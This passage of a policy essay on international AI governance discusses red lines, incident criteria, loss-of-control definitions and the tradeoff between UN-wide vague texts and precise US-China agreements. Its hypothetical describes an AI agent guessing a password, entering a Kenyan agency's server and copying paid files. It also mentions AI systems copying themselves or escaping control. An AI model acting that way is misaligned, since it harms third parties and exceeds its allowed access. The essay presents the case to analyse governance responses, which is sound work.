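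The contributors also worry that, as developers increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, people may struggle to understand the oversight system itself. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents. Several are operational, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

This agreement was relatively easy to reach. The contributors spoke for themselves, and Casper and Mindermann emphasise that the result is not a policy document. They argue that countries can share research priorities with little or no loss of competitive advantage. A government that promised to halt a model would give up much more.

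Some scientists have gone further and proposed red lines, meaning things that AI must never do or be able to do. Chinese and Western scientists proposed several in Beijing in March 2024, at one of their International Dialogues on AI Safety. One prohibits any AI system from being *able* to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Another prohibits AI systems from *taking actions* that unduly increase their power.

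The rule on copying follows the threshold reading, because a model could break it by showing the ability in a laboratory. Regulators would need capability tests to enforce it. The rule on power is operational, because a model breaks it only by taking some action, so regulators would need records of real use. Calling both rules "red lines" hides this difference. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI use the term in a third way, for an unacceptable outcome.

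In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people called on governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. The New Delhi Declaration, which 90 countries have since endorsed, contains no red lines.

### Eight criteria for an international response

Incident rules can set out what should happen after an event even if there is no complete theory of control. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado, 2026) proposes eight criteria, which officials would apply in order. Some screen out irrelevant cases, one triggers an immediate response, and the rest concern harm and its spread.

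In a hypothetical incident, a Canadian company's AI agent is collecting rainfall data when it guesses a password, enters a server of Kenya's weather agency and copies some files that the agency normally sells for a small fee. Kenyan staff notice after two days and write to the company, which stops the agent within minutes. The clean-up costs $3,000.

| Criterion | Answer in this case |
|---|---|
| 1. Did AI help cause the incident? | Yes |
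| 2. Does it belong to an excluded field, such as military use? | No |
| 3. Is there an immediate trigger: help with weapons of mass destruction, the removal of model weights, or loss of developer control? | Depends on the meaning of "control" |
| 4. Is it part of a wider pattern? | Not as far as anyone knows |
| 5. Is the harm severe on a five-level scale? | No |
| 6. Does stopping its spread require coordination between countries? | No, once the agent has stopped |
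| 7. Is there irreversible harm with effects beyond the affected country? | No |
| 8. Is it a near miss that reveals a risk to other developers or countries? | Probably, so an alert may be justified |

The criteria settle most of the case, but the third depends on what "loss of control" means. On the operational reading, the company lost control when its agent entered the server, so the third criterion calls for an immediate international response to $3,000 of damage. On the threshold reading, the company still had control because it could stop the agent as soon as it tried, so officials would continue down the list and at most send an alert.

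Gomez and Machado have good reason to put loss of developer control near the top. If a system really has escaped, there may be little time to act, and proof of harm could come too late. They criticise rules that wait for confirmed harm for the same reason. They also acknowledge that loss of control is one of the areas where definitions are weakest.

A more specific trigger would help. Officials could escalate at once if a developer had tried for an hour to stop a system without success, or could not account for all its copies. The agent in Kenya would not meet this test, but a system spreading between data centres would, and people who hold either reading could agree on that. The test would miss a dangerous model that nobody had yet tried to stop, so capability assessments would still be needed.

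The case also shows why the fourth criterion is hard to apply. If the same agent had entered servers in ten countries, each government might have seen only a minor $3,000 incident. They would have discovered the pattern only by pooling their reports. Gomez and Machado found that pooling reports requires shared definitions, compatible data formats and agreements to exchange data, so even good criteria depend on cooperation that does not yet exist.

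### Broad agreement or precise wording

The best argument for vague texts is that there may be no alternative at the UN. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that Baerbock called finding agreement among its 193 members "almost impossible". A vague text can also lead to something more definite. At Bletchley, governments that had agreed only on "issues of control" promised to support research into frontier AI safety, and most of them accepted much clearer wording six months later.

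The disadvantage is that a government can hardly break a promise this vague. If an AI agent from one signatory's country entered another signatory's network and the first government did not disclose it, that government would not clearly violate any of the four summit texts. The Paris and New Delhi summits showed that later texts are not necessarily more precise.

How many countries need to sign an agreement depends on its purpose. The United States and China produced 94 of the 107 notable models (88%) that the United Nations panel counted for 2025. To limit what companies may build, a precise agreement between these two countries would achieve far more than a vague one among 90. Such a limit would achieve little if either country stayed out.

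Incident notification needs many more countries to take part, because an agent can enter a server anywhere and the victim may be the first to notice. These countries would also need precise wording, but a short list of reportable events would be enough, as in the US-China case. They would not have to agree on a level of capability that most of them could not measure.

Combining the two seems more promising than another general declaration. The countries that build frontier models would accept limits and tests, and every country could report incidents and receive warnings. Other governments might still see the limits as a way to protect the leading companies. They would have less reason to think so if the agreement also paid to train their investigators and gave them a right to prompt notice when a foreign AI agent entered their systems.
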